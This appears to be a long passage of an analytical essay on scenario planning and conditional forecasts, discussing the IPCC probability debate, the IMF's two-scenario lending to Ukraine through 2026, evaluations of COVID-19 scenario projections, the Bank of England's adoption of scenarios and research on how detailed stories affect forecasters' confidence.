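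Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios.

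Schneider worried that readers given no probabilities would supply their own, by picking a scenario that suited them or by treating all of them as equally likely. That July, climate modellers who wanted a probability distribution for warming gave 35 of the emissions scenarios equal weight, because the panel had not assigned any probabilities. Their 90% range for warming between 1990 and 2100 was 1.7 to 4.9°C. As with FEMA's list, equal weights make the answer depend on how many scenarios of each kind somebody happened to write, even though they can look neutral.

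Grubler and Nakicenovic also had good reason to argue that science could not determine the likelihood of events so far ahead. Another estimate from 2001 put the 90% range for the same period at 1.1 to 4.5°C. Both ranges are stated to a tenth of a degree, but their lower ends differ by 0.6 degrees, which a planner who saw only one range would not have known. Emissions also depend on what governments do after reading the forecasts, so a probability for a high-emissions scenario is partly a guess about what those governments will decide.

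The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) sets out both positions without choosing between them. Those who want probabilities add that experts, unlike most readers, have techniques for controlling known biases in such judgements. But Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers tend to believe the probabilities that fit their existing values and priorities. If so, publishing expert probabilities won't stop readers from using their own.

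The argument resumed in 2020, after Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote that a widely used high-emissions scenario was highly unlikely and that scenarios should have probabilities. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, agreed that the IPCC should say the scenario was not among the most likely. But they opposed a single set of best-estimate probabilities because they thought it could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty and lead to costly adjustments later.

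*Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* has since compared the climate scenarios with probabilistic simulations from four models and judged a similar high-emissions scenario unlikely for the second half of the century. People on both sides can therefore rank some scenarios without agreeing on a full distribution, which the IPCC was unwilling to do in 2000.

Lempert and colleagues offer a way to settle part of the dispute by separating the use of probability as a claim about the world from its use in working out which beliefs would change the decision. In the option example without a delay, the ministry should buy any month with more than a 53% chance of being needed, reserve those between 8% and 53%, and leave the rest uncovered. An official who puts the chance of a four-year war at 10% and one who puts it at 40% would both reserve months 25 to 48, so they don't need to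 resolve their disagreement. A third official who puts it at 5% would leave those months uncovered, so that disagreement is worth arguing about.

This works less well for a firm commitment such as Ukraine's budget, because any amount the finance ministry funds implies a view of how likely a longer war is. Lempert and colleagues accept that probability-first planning is probably more useful when there are few ways to hedge, as is the case for the ministry with a 24-month delivery delay. That ministry can use unweighted scenarios to see that a four-year war would be a disaster, but it needs at least a rough probability to decide how many months to buy.

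### Signs of a bad scenario set

Readers given a low, a middle and a high case tend to take the middle one as the forecast. If the war ministry published scenarios of 12, 24 and 48 months, many people would conclude that it expected two years of war, even though it gives a 24-month war only a 25% chance. Publishing an even number of cases removes the middle one, but that doesn't help much if the ministry calls one of them the main scenario, as Ukraine's did.

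Another bad sign is when every scenario needs the same resources. A planner can check this by covering up the descriptions and comparing only the requirements. Identical requirements are good news if the futures really are different, as they were for the British order of demobilisation. But perhaps more often the planners have varied the politics and the growth rate and left out anything that would force a new budget. If none of the scenarios would make the existing plan fail, the set probably needs a harsher one.

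The last sign is a trigger with no budget, because it can only set off a request for money. Suppose the ministry's supplier delivers in six months, but parliament takes another six to approve the payment. The true delay is then twelve months, and the conditional plan saves 2.1 billion dollars instead of 4.35 billion.

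## The IMF's two-scenario financing of Ukraine

Since March 2023 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, has financed Ukraine under a plan with two assumed end dates for the war. The IMF lent money based on this plan and its staff revised it every few months, so it is a good case for studying what a second scenario adds.

The plan also helps explain why Ukraine's June declarations kept assuming peace. According to the IMF's *2026 Article IV Consultation and First Review of the Extended Arrangement* (2026), Ukraine's government prepared the 2026 declaration in consultation with IMF staff, and the declaration's deficits match those in the IMF's baseline. This supports the charitable reading that the declaration was partly a commitment to lenders.

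### A loan that has to work in two futures

Before approving a regular loan, the IMF's board must be satisfied that the borrower's economic programme will solve its shortage of foreign currency and that the IMF will be repaid. Staff normally show this with one central forecast. Nobody had a credible forecast for Ukraine after the invasion, so in 2022 the IMF gave it only emergency loans, which have looser requirements. These loans totalled 2.7 billion dollars.

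The IMF's *Changes to the Fund's Financing Assurances Policy* (2023) made a larger loan possible. It covers cases of "exceptionally high uncertainty", in which five conditions all hold. The shock is outside the government's control, and its effects depend on events that economic policy can't influence. The need for foreign currency is severe and hard to estimate. No single scenario can serve as the central one, and creditor governments can't tell how much debt they would have to forgive.

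In such a case, staff work out two complete scenarios. In the baseline the shock fades on an assumed date, and in the downside it lasts longer. The programme has to restore the country's finances in both. Staff reasoned that a programme that works in two widely separated scenarios should also work in anything between them.

Staff are supposed to make the downside scenario as severe as possible while still allowing the programme to succeed. The scenario may therefore be much milder than the worst war that could happen.

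The donors' money comes under an older rule that applies to all the IMF's regular loans. The rule requires firm commitments from donors for the next 12 months and "good prospects" of enough money for the rest of the programme.

Under the 2023 policy change, creditor governments promise at the start to give the debt relief needed in the baseline scenario. They also promise any further relief that proves necessary once the uncertainty lifts, and the downside scenario indicates how much that might be. If the uncertainty hasn't lifted by the programme's last review, they use the best estimate available then. Ukraine's government creditors first suspended its payments and left the final settlement for later. Private creditors couldn't use this arrangement and had to restructure their loans in the meantime.

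The board approved a four-year loan of $15.6 billion on 31 March 2023, two weeks after it considered the policy. IMF (2023) described the loan as part of a $115 billion package, most of it from other lenders and donors. Thirteen member countries promised to make sure that Ukraine could repay the IMF, and by 2026 the number had grown to 23.

### The record of end dates

In the table, the financing need is the total Ukraine has to get from abroad over the programme, including donor money, IMF loans and debt relief.

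| Date | Assumed end of war, baseline | Assumed end of war, downside | Need, baseline (billion dollars) | Need, downside (billion dollars) | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (first programme) | Mid-2024 | End of 2025 | 115 | 140 | 2023–27 |
| December 2024 | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 | 148 | 177 | 2023–27 |
| June 2025 | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 | 153 | 165 | 2023–27 |
| February 2026 (new programme) | End of 2026 | Frozen conflict by end of 2028 | 136.5 | 146.3 | 2026–29 |
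| July 2026 | End of 2026 | Frozen conflict by end of 2028 | 140.3 | 149.5 | 2026–29 |
| November 2026 | War continues throughout 2027 | – | 32–34 for 2027 and 17 for 2028, still without a source | – | 2027 and 2028 only |

The two programmes cover different years, so the drop from 153 to 136.5 billion doesn't mean that Ukraine needed less. The November figures, from Report's *IMF estimates Ukraine's financing deficit for 2027* (2026), include only money that nobody has yet agreed to provide, so they can't be compared with the totals above them either.

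Press accounts of these dates conflict. Interfax-Ukraine's *IMF Board to receive new 4-year Ukraine program for approval* (2026) says the first programme assumed the war would end by March 2027, but that is when the four-year loan was due to expire. VOV World, a Vietnamese broadcaster, gave late 2025, which was the baseline in the programme's last year, not the original one.

Accounts published between April and July 2026 also disagreed about whether the IMF had changed the new programme's baseline. It had not, and the staff report of 6 July describes the baseline as "continuing to assume that the war ends this year". In November, the IMF began to assume that the war would last through 2027.

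The February programme also had an upside scenario, the first since late 2023, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Terms of peace deal to be crucial for Ukraine's macroeconomic outlook* (2026). It included more ambitious reforms, more investment and more refugees returning after the war, but it wasn't a plan for an early peace. The IMF promised to recalibrate the programme quickly if peace came early, though the scenario didn't set out a smaller financing need for that case.

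### End dates that fell behind the calendar

The war outlasted both original end dates. That alone doesn't show that the IMF chose badly, because even a sensible bad case will sometimes be too mild. The IMF attached no probabilities to its scenarios, but McRae's finding that half of all wars still running end within the next fifteen months gives a rough check on them.

| Date | Months to baseline end | Chance of a longer war | Months to downside end | Chance of a longer war |
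|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 15 | 50% | 33 | 22% |
| December 2024 | 12 | 57% | 18 | 44% |
| June 2025 | 6 | 76% | 12 | 57% |
| February 2026 | 10 | 63% | 34 | 21% |
| July 2026 | 5 | 79% | 29 | 26% |

By this measure the original scenarios were reasonable. The baseline was at the median, and the downside had about a one-in-five chance of being too short. Over the next 27 months the IMF moved the downside's end date by only six months, so by June 2025 the war was more likely than not to outlast even the downside. The percentages are crude, and a frozen conflict isn't quite the end of a war. But forecasters at the time were also more cautious than the IMF. At the end of April 2025, the RAND crowd gave a 62% chance that there would be no ceasefire before 2026, whereas the IMF's June baseline assumed the war would be over by then.

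The programme's own expiry date probably contributed to this. Ukraine needed some time after the war to restore its finances, and it had to do so before March 2027. As that date approached, both scenarios could allow for less and less further fighting. For the new programme, the IMF's *Request for an Extended Arrangement Under the Extended Fund Facility* (2026) assumes that fighting in the downside scenario dies down by the end of 2028, because staff expected Ukraine to need at least a year for the remaining measures and 2029 is the last full year of the loan. Staff also consulted security experts about the war, but whatever the experts said, staff could not have used a downside in which the war lasted until 2031, because the programme would have failed.

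### Separating the length of the war from its cost

A forecast of the financing need can be wrong because the war lasts longer than expected or because each year costs more. These two causes can be roughly separated for the first programme, because its totals all cover the same years. In March 2023 the IMF estimated that a war lasting until the end of 2025 would require 140 billion dollars. Once that became the baseline end date, the IMF estimated 148 billion in December 2024 and 153 billion in June 2025. So for a war of the same length, the later estimates were 6% to 9% higher than the original.

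The baseline need rose by 38 billion between March 2023 and June 2025. In the original scenarios, the longer war added 25 billion, which leaves 13 billion for everything else. The 25 billion figure probably overstates the effect of duration, because the early downside scenarios also allowed for more intense fighting.

The need also depends on how much foreign currency Ukraine is expected to hold in reserve. The IMF's March 2023 baseline projected reserves of 35.6 billion dollars at the end of 2025, but they reached 57.3 billion, so some of the extra money went into reserves. That was sensible during a war, but it means that nobody can check the forecast need against a true figure the way they can check a forecast end date.

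The error is larger for budget deficits. The February 2026 staff report gives the new baseline and its changes since June 2025, so we can align the two forecasts by their assumed end year for the war.

| Budget deficit before grants, % of GDP | Last year of war | First year after | Second year after | Third year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 forecast (war ends in 2025) | 22.3 | 10.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
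| February 2026 forecast (war ends in 2026) | 19.4 | 17.8 | 11.1 | 5.5 |

The forecast deficit for 2027 rose 12.2 percentage points, from 5.6% to 17.8% of national output. Shifting the June 2025 forecast a year later accounts for 4.8 of those points. The other 7.4 came from a different view of the first year of peace, in which Ukraine would still spend heavily on defence while starting to rebuild. Getting the end date right in June 2025 would therefore have removed well under half of the revision. A finance ministry that had estimated its needs for "the first year after the war", whenever that came, would still have had the wrong amount.

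The IMF's totals also leave out much of the cost of weapons. For example, the European Union agreed in December 2025 to lend Ukraine 90 billion euros over two years, partly for defence procurement. Because the weapons money comes in and goes straight out again, IMF staff treat it as having no effect on the deficit or on reserves. This may be why the prime minister's November figure of 70 billion euros is much larger than the IMF's gap for 2027. The 30 billion euros of it meant for the budget deficit is close to the IMF's 32–34 billion dollars.

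### Who would pay for a longer war

The policy called for donors to commit clearly to extra support in the downside scenario. The July 2026 staff report shows how much of that support was new money.

| 2026–29, billion dollars | Baseline | Downside |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall before outside help | 123.3 | 159.5 |
| Change in reserves | +16.9 | −10.0 |
| Financing need | 140.3 | 149.5 |
| Met by official financing, mainly from the EU | 128.7 | 128.7 |
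| Met by the IMF | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Met by debt relief | 2.8 | 12.0 |
| Met by money raised earlier | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the downside scenario, two more years of declining but continued fighting raise the shortfall by 36.2 billion dollars, but donors provide the same amount as in the baseline. Ukraine covers about three-quarters of the extra shortfall by ending the period with smaller reserves, and debt relief covers the rest. Reserves fall to 79.5% of the IMF's benchmark for adequacy, compared with 124.5% in the baseline. The government also raises value-added tax and borrows more from Ukrainian banks. IMF staff warned in February that this borrowing might require "financial repression", meaning rules that push banks to lend to the state.

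The downside scenario was therefore partly funded in advance. Creditor governments had promised further debt relief, which would reduce Ukraine's payments but not bring in money for salaries or pensions. Private creditors had made no such promise, though Ukraine had committed to asking them for more relief. No donor had agreed to pay more if the war continued into January 2027.

The 12-month rule didn't fill this gap either. In July the IMF counted $56 billion of firm financing for the year to June 2027, but that was the amount Ukraine needed if the war ended in 2026.

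In November staff had to change the assumption. Interfax-Ukraine's *IMF sees Ukraine's GDP down 0.5% in 2026, 1.0% in 2027* (2026) quotes them as citing a worse security situation, more intense attacks on the economy and a war that continued throughout 2027. Six weeks before the new year, Ukraine had no source for $32–34 billion of its 2027 financing need, an amount equal to about three-quarters of the total need for that year in the July baseline.

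The July downside had also assumed fighting in 2027, but it put that year's need only 1.6 billion above the baseline's. Before any use of reserves, the extra shortfall was still only 7.4 billion. The November gap may overstate the error, because it may include donor money that staff had expected in July but no longer counted on, and staff may also have become less willing to let reserves fall. But the difference is large enough that anyone who had used the downside as a budget for a longer war would have been far short of the money needed.

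This time the downside scenario assumed a long enough war, but the economy did worse than the scenario allowed for. In July the downside had growth of 0.5% in both 2026 and 2027, but in November the IMF forecast contractions of 0.5% and 1%. When staff designed the new downside in February, they deliberately replaced a sharp intensification of the war with a longer war, because the first programme had wrongly assumed a short one. The attacks then intensified from late July.

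### Whether the reviews came in time

The IMF handles uncertainty about when the war will end mainly by repeatedly revising the end date it assumes. When it announced a preliminary agreement on the new programme in November 2025, it said it would recalibrate the programme as needed at each review, depending on progress towards ending the war (IMF, 2025). The first programme had eight reviews in 27 months, all on time according to the IMF. Because commitments were rolling, donors' pledges never depended entirely on a forecast made in 2023.

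Even so, the IMF lagged behind the Ukrainian government two years in a row. When the finance ministry drafted its wartime budget in September 2025, the IMF still assumed in its latest review that the war would end that year. In 2026 the IMF did not follow the ministry's September draft until November. This two-month delay matters a good deal because parliament has to pass the budget by the end of the year and lenders need months to approve new money.

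Reviews can also be delayed. The new programme's second review was due in September 2026, but the IMF combined it with the third and began both on 9 November, according to Capital.ua's *МВФ очікує скорочення ВВП України на 0,5% у 2026 році* (2026). In the same reviews, the IMF checks whether Ukraine has passed tax laws and reformed state companies, so a dispute over a tax law can delay a correction to the war assumption, even though the two are largely unrelated.

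Correcting the first programme would not have been enough, because a war lasting through 2026 would have left Ukraine three months to restore its finances before the loan expired, and the IMF doesn't make loans of this type for longer than four years. Ukraine asked for a new programme in September 2025. On 26 February 2026 the board approved one of 8.1 billion dollars (IMF (2026)) and cancelled the old loan. Ukraine had received 10.6 billion dollars of the old loan by the last review (IMF (2025)), and about 5 billion of it was never paid out.

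The changeover probably did little immediate harm. Ukraine didn't receive an instalment of 1.6 billion dollars due in December 2025, but it got 1.5 billion when the new programme was approved, and large payments from other donors late in the year had left it with a cash buffer. But the change also postponed the deadline for creditor governments, which had promised a final debt settlement before the first loan expired in March 2027 and can now wait until the new programme's last review, in late 2029.

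### How well the method worked

The best argument for the method is that it let the IMF lend. Under the old rules, the IMF could offer only emergency loans or a programme built on a central forecast that nobody believed. Staff wrote in the policy paper that refusing regular loans to a country with sound policies would make the IMF look irrelevant or ineffective. Ukraine kept its inflation and currency under reasonable control through four years of war, and the IMF gives the programme part of the credit. It is hard to tell how much the programme deserves, because Ukraine also had very large grants and loans from elsewhere.

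Delaying the final debt settlement was also a good use of a condition. If creditor governments had written down Ukraine's debt in 2023 on the assumption that the war would end in mid-2024, they would almost certainly have had to write it down again. Private creditors did settle early, in 2024–25, and the IMF's staff report already allows for a possible second restructuring of the debt Ukraine owes them.

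The weakness of this approach is that the baseline is used for planning, although the policy applies only where no scenario is central enough to plan on. The February 2026 report says that the baseline "guides annual and medium-term budget planning and near-term financing needs". Because no probabilities were published, donors had no way to see that the baseline probably assumed too short a war, and they had every reason to pledge the amount it called for. The rules may also favour an early end date for the war, because the IMF can't lend unless Ukraine is shown to be able to pay its debts, and a long war makes that harder to show.

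In 2023, IMF staff warned that if they misjudged the scenarios, events would move quickly towards the downside, needs would exceed what donors had promised, and political fatigue would make it hard to raise the difference. By December 2024, the baseline financing need already exceeded the original downside figure. Donors then found more money, so staff were right about the growing need but too pessimistic about political fatigue, at least until late 2026.

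In an assessment attached to the staff's request for the next loan, the IMF called for larger buffers in the baseline, a downside scenario with a substantially longer war, and a better way of deciding when the exceptional uncertainty is over. The assessment is fairly frank but not independent, and it treats the problem mainly as one of setting the two scenarios better. Judging by the July figures, the more important omission seems to have been a donor commitment that would grow if the war went on, because the official financing in the plan would have been the same 128.7 billion dollars without a second scenario.

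## Tests of conditional forecasts and scenarios

The IMF's July 2026 downside scenario assumed that the war in Ukraine would continue. It has, but with heavier attacks than the scenario assumed, so comparing the scenario's figures with events doesn't show how good its forecasts were. Most conditional forecasts have this problem. When the condition isn't met exactly, an error may come from the model or from the difference between the assumed condition and what happened.

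Supporters of conditional forecasts and scenarios may claim that the forecasts are more accurate, that people who use scenarios are more aware of how uncertain the future is, or that those people make better decisions. Researchers have tested accuracy most thoroughly. The few experiments on awareness have had conflicting results. Studies of decisions mostly test whether scenarios change people's choices, which is easier to measure than whether the new choices are better.

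### Marking a forecast whose condition did not occur

Suppose a finance ministry forecasts that a war will cost 100 billion dollars if it ends after 12 months and 160 billion if it ends after 24. The war ends after 15 months and costs 130 billion. Both forecasts differ from the actual cost by 30 billion, but neither was for a 15-month war.

The ministry's model adds 5 billion for each extra month, so given the correct figure of 15 months, it would have forecast 115 billion, which is still 15 billion too low. That error is a fairer measure of the model, but it doesn't show how accurate the two published forecasts were. The ministry may have overlooked a fixed cost of 15 billion or underestimated the cost of each month after the twelfth.

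| Length of war | Ministry's model (billion dollars) | True cost if it overlooked a fixed 15 billion | True cost if each later month costs 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100 | 115 | 100 |
| 15 months | 115 | 130 | 130 |
| 24 months | 160 | 175 | 220 |

Both explanations fit the one war that happened, but they imply different errors in the long-war forecast. It was 15 billion too low if the ministry overlooked a fixed cost, and 60 billion too low if it underestimated the monthly cost. Someone who only compared the forecast of 160 billion with the actual cost of 130 billion would have wrongly concluded that the forecast was too high.

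*Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) splits the gap between a projection and an event into two parts. *Model error* is the projection minus what would have happened in the scenario it assumed. *Scenario error* is that outcome minus what did happen. For the long-war forecast with an overlooked fixed cost, model error is 160 − 175 = −15 and scenario error is 175 − 130 = 45, which add up to the observed 30. The two errors can cancel out. If the 15-month war had cost 160 billion, the long-war forecast would have matched the actual cost, although the model would have been 45 billion too low for a 15-month war.

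Model error matters most to a planner deciding whether to trust the model again, but calculating it requires an outcome that nobody observed. Howerton and Lessler compare three ways to estimate it. The simplest is to score only the scenarios that came close to reality. The second is to rerun the model with the actual conditions in many places, see how its error varies with those conditions, and use this to estimate the error in the original scenarios. The third is to use data from many places to estimate what would have happened in each scenario, and compare the projections with those estimates.

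Howerton and Lessler tested three ways of evaluating scenario projections on simulated epidemics in 50 places, where the true model error was known. The projections assumed that 30% or 50% of people would be vaccinated, and the actual share in each place fell between the two. Scoring only the nearest scenario gave systematically biased estimates of the error. Rerunning the models reproduced the true spread of errors in 14 of 20 comparisons, and estimating the unobserved outcomes did so in 10 of 20. Real evaluations will probably do worse, because the simulated data were perfect and the projection models had nearly the right structure.

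Climate scientists have made a similar correction with real data. A climate model's projection depends on assumed *forcings*, which are outside influences on temperature such as greenhouse gases. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) examined models published between 1970 and 2007. They used the roughly linear relationship between forcing and temperature to correct for wrong assumptions about forcings, and found that 14 of 17 projections were then consistent with the warming that had occurred.

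A war planner can't use either of the better methods in the simulation, because both need many places where the condition turned out differently, and there is only one war in Ukraine. Rerunning a model can show its error for the war's actual length, as in the example, but not for a longer war. Modellers who rerun a model may also be tempted to use what they have learned since the original forecast. Howerton and Lessler suggest preparing in advance a simple substitute for each model that can give the model's projection for any value of the condition.

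*Scenario design for infectious disease projections* recommends writing the evaluation plan at the same time as the scenarios, and suggests choosing conditions that somebody will be able to measure later. For example, a scenario could specify the number of months a war lasts rather than "a significant improvement in security".

### Sixteen rounds of COVID-19 scenarios

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked independent teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) examines the hub's 16 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022. The hub published 14 rounds. One was for practice, and the Omicron variant made another obsolete before publication. Thirteen teams took part, with four to nine in each round, and their projections covered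 12 to 52 weeks. Some of the evaluators also ran the hub, so the review was not independent.

Each round had four scenarios, nearly always made by combining two values of one uncertain factor with two values of another. For example, vaccination might be high or low, and a new variant might spread more or less easily. The designers usually wanted the true value to fall between the two they had chosen. The evaluators found data to check 19 of the 28 such factors in the published rounds, and the true value fell between the two assumptions for 14 of them. Vaccination was higher than both assumptions in one round and lower than both in another. The evaluators found no suitable data to check the assumptions about measures such as distancing.

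New variants were a more serious problem for the scenarios. In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not allowed for became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projections. The hub also took an average of five weeks, a long time in an epidemic, to publish projections after settling the scenarios.

To score the models, Howerton and colleagues dropped the 79 of 400 weeks that came after an unexpected variant had passed 50% of infections nationally. For the remaining weeks with usable data, they picked the scenario whose assumptions were closest to what had happened, and gave two scenarios equal weight when they couldn't choose between them. In total, they scored 292 weeks and just under a third of all combinations of scenario and week.

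The error scores in the table are for the hub's *ensemble*, which combined the teams' probabilities after discarding the highest and lowest values. The score penalises ranges that miss the outcome and ranges that are very wide. A ratio below 1 means the ensemble did better than the method it was compared with.

| Ensemble result | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 95% interval | 79% | 80% | 78% |
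| Error score relative to a no-change forecast | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Error score relative to four-week-ahead forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The combined models' 95% ranges missed about one outcome in five, when they should have missed only one in twenty. Individual models' ranges were much less reliable, and the typical model's captured only 40% to 42% of outcomes. Considering four scenarios in every round didn't make the teams' ranges within each scenario wide enough. Combining several teams' models helped much more.

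The ensemble clearly beat a no-change forecast, which assumes that current levels will continue, though not in every round. In its worst round for cases, its error score was more than three times that of the no-change forecast. The ensemble did worse overall than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which could mostly use more recent data. But a hospital deciding in March how many nurses to hire for September can't use a forecast that won't exist until August, so the no-change forecast is the more useful comparison for long-range planning.

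Even that comparison overstates how useful the hub's advice would have been. The evaluators chose the scenario whose conditions were closest to what happened after the fact, but in March the hospital would have had four scenarios and no way to know which to use. The scores measure how well the models did given roughly the right condition, and a planner also needs the probability of each condition.

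The ensemble was weakest at predicting when numbers would rise. It correctly predicted whether they would rise, fall or stay level 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing and 34% for assuming that the current trend would continue. But it identified only 24% of increases, when hospitals most need warning.

Howerton and colleagues' method discards the weeks when the conditions clearly failed, so it can't divide the total error into a percentage from wrong conditions and a percentage from wrong models. Howerton and Lessler later found this nearest-scenario method to be biased, so some error from wrong conditions probably remains in the scores.

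For some rounds, we can tell whether errors came from the assumptions or the models. The two rounds before the Delta wave had assumptions on either side of Delta's true transmissibility, but the projections still missed the wave's size and timing and scored worse than in any other period. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behaviour during the early-summer lull, which would make these mostly model errors. The assumptions were also sound for the first Omicron wave, and this time the ensemble beat the four-week forecasts for cases and hospital admissions. Early Omicron data from South Africa helped the scenario designers.

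If the models were sound, the scenarios with the most realistic assumptions should have produced the most accurate projections. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a scenario with less realistic assumptions did better, which suggests that some of the hub's projections were accurate even though their assumptions were wrong.

Two rounds of projections also directly informed the American recommendation of September 2022 to offer new boosters to a wide range of ages. A decision like this depends on the difference between the scenarios with and without boosters. If a model's projections of hospital admissions were 10,000 too high in both scenarios, the difference would still be exactly right, but a smaller error in only one scenario could make it badly wrong. Howerton and colleagues did not assess such differences, so their scores can't show how good the advice on boosters was.

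### Scenarios in Sweden and Norway

In *Comparison between simulated scenarios and Swedish COVID-19 cases throughout the pandemic* (2025), Darabi, Galanis and colleagues evaluated scenarios from Sweden's Public Health Agency, where most of them worked. They compared 27 scenarios from 11 rounds with recorded cases, using the timing of the peak, the total number of cases and the speed of the rise and fall. Nine of the 27 scenarios resembled the recorded cases, and seven of the 11 rounds included at least one of those nine.

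The seven rounds are weaker evidence than they seem. If each scenario independently has a one-in-three chance of resembling events, a round with three scenarios will include at least one match about 70% of the time. An agency can raise this figure by publishing more scenarios, without making any of them more useful.

The count also depends on the definition of a match. Darabi and colleagues set their threshold partly by judging which curves looked similar. Three more conventional measures gave between 4 and 11 matches, and only three scenarios matched on all four measures. The evaluation compared case numbers, not the assumptions behind them, so a scenario could match for the wrong reasons.

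A Norwegian example shows that timing matters as well as size. *The accuracy of forecasted hospital admission for respiratory tract infections in children* compared four scenarios with monthly admissions of children up to the age of five. The "business as usual" scenario assumed a return to pre-pandemic trends and put the 2021–22 peak at 915 admissions. The actual peak was 1,810, in November 2021. Another scenario put the peak at 1,763 admissions in January 2022, which was almost the right size but two months late. A hospital planning for that scenario would have had about half the capacity it needed in November and nearly five times what it needed in January.

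Evaluations that cover many places could use the better methods from the simulation. The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, which opened in March 2022 and was modeled on the American hub, asked for projections for 32 countries, according to *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*. If vaccination or policy differed enough between countries, evaluators could use those differences to estimate outcomes in the scenarios that didn't occur.

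### The Bank of England after the Bernanke review

Central banks have used conditional forecasts for longer than epidemic modellers have, and for a different purpose. The Bank of England's main forecast assumes that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect. The Bank sets its own interest rate, so its decisions can make that assumption false.

After the Bank of England, like many others, failed to foresee the lasting rise in inflation, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke published his review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, in April 2024. It contains 12 recommendations, according to the Bank's *Forecasting for Monetary Policy making and communication* (2024). He proposed "expanded use of alternative scenarios" (City AM, *Bank of England commits to ‘once in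 a generation’ reform*). He also wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast, but did not recommend that it publish its own projection of interest rates.

Bernanke supported publishing scenarios mainly because they would help explain policy, which they can do without making the central forecast more accurate. He thought the public would learn more from them about why the Bank had chosen a policy, what could make the forecast wrong, and whether the policy would still work if the economy turned out differently.

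The central forecast may not have been unusually bad. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found in a formal evaluation that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite large errors in recent years. If every method missed the rise in inflation, switching to another would not have prevented the surprise. *BoE Forecast Report*, by the consultancy Continuum Economics, says that the Federal Reserve and Sweden's central bank already used alternative scenarios or similar tools and made much the same errors.

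That is a good reply to anyone who expects scenarios to improve accuracy, but not to Bernanke's argument. A better test would be whether a central bank that had published a high-inflation scenario raised interest rates sooner once inflation began to rise, or whether the rate rise surprised investors less.

The Bank adopted much of this approach. In *Managing the present, shaping the future*, a November 2024 speech, Clare Lombardelli, its deputy governor for monetary policy, announced plans to put scenarios "closer to the heart of policymaking and communications". The Bank has since moved to scenario-based forecasting. Former members of its interest-rate committee said in Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* that this was still the best way to forecast the likely path of policy in such uncertain times. Their opinion carries some weight because of their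 experience, but it isn't a measured result.

Some economists expected the change to do harm. *The Bernanke Review*, by Aikman and Barwell, collects responses to the proposals. In one, Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price warned that basing guidance about interest rates on scenarios might raise the extra return that investors demand for holding British assets. If investors can't tell which scenario the Bank believes, they may want to be paid for that uncertainty. The extra return can at least be measured, though the effect of scenarios on it would be hard to separate from everything else that affects the price of government debt.

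Economic forecasts for 2026 that depended on the length of the conflict in the Middle East can't be fully scored yet, because statistics offices won't have growth and inflation figures for the whole year until early 2027. Even then, forecasters who published a short and a long case will need to agree on what counts as the end of the conflict and say what their models would have forecast for its actual length.

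### Detailed stories and confidence

A scenario is usually a story, and a well-told story can make an event seem more likely than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional forecasters in 1982 and published the results in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it requires an invasion as well as the suspension. But the average estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

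Adding a plausible cause to a scenario can therefore make it seem more probable to a planner when it should seem less probable. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* also reports that scenario exercises led experts to give possible futures probabilities that added up to more than 100%. A summary of the book by CXO Advisory links this to open-minded experts, who otherwise made the best forecasts. They seem to have been good at imagining how each future might happen, and so became too willing to believe in all of them.

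The invented war from the earlier sections had a 15% chance of lasting 48 months. Suppose a workshop describes three ways it could last that long (failed talks, a new offensive or foreign intervention), and the forecasters give each a 10% chance. If they leave the other probabilities alone, the total is 115%. Scaling everything back to 100% gives the 48-month war a 26% chance, which is just enough to change the ministry's best firm order from 24 months of supplies to 48, even though nobody has learned anything new about the war.

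Supporters of scenarios usually argue that people are too confident and benefit from being pushed to consider other possibilities. In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts’ judgment of long-range investment decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only two earlier experiments on whether scenarios change confidence, with opposite results. Schoemaker (1993) asked business students to forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share, and they widened the ranges around their forecasts after working with scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast the answers to social questions fifty years ahead, such as the size of the world's population. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group.

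Phadnis and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the disagreement. Schoemaker's students had chosen the issues themselves, so they knew more about them. His study also had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges anyway after thinking about the question for longer.

Wider ranges improve a forecast only if the original ranges were too narrow. Checking this requires comparing the ranges with outcomes, as Howerton and colleagues did for the COVID-19 projections. Phadnis and colleagues don't describe such a comparison in either experiment.

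### Questions about what would change a forecast

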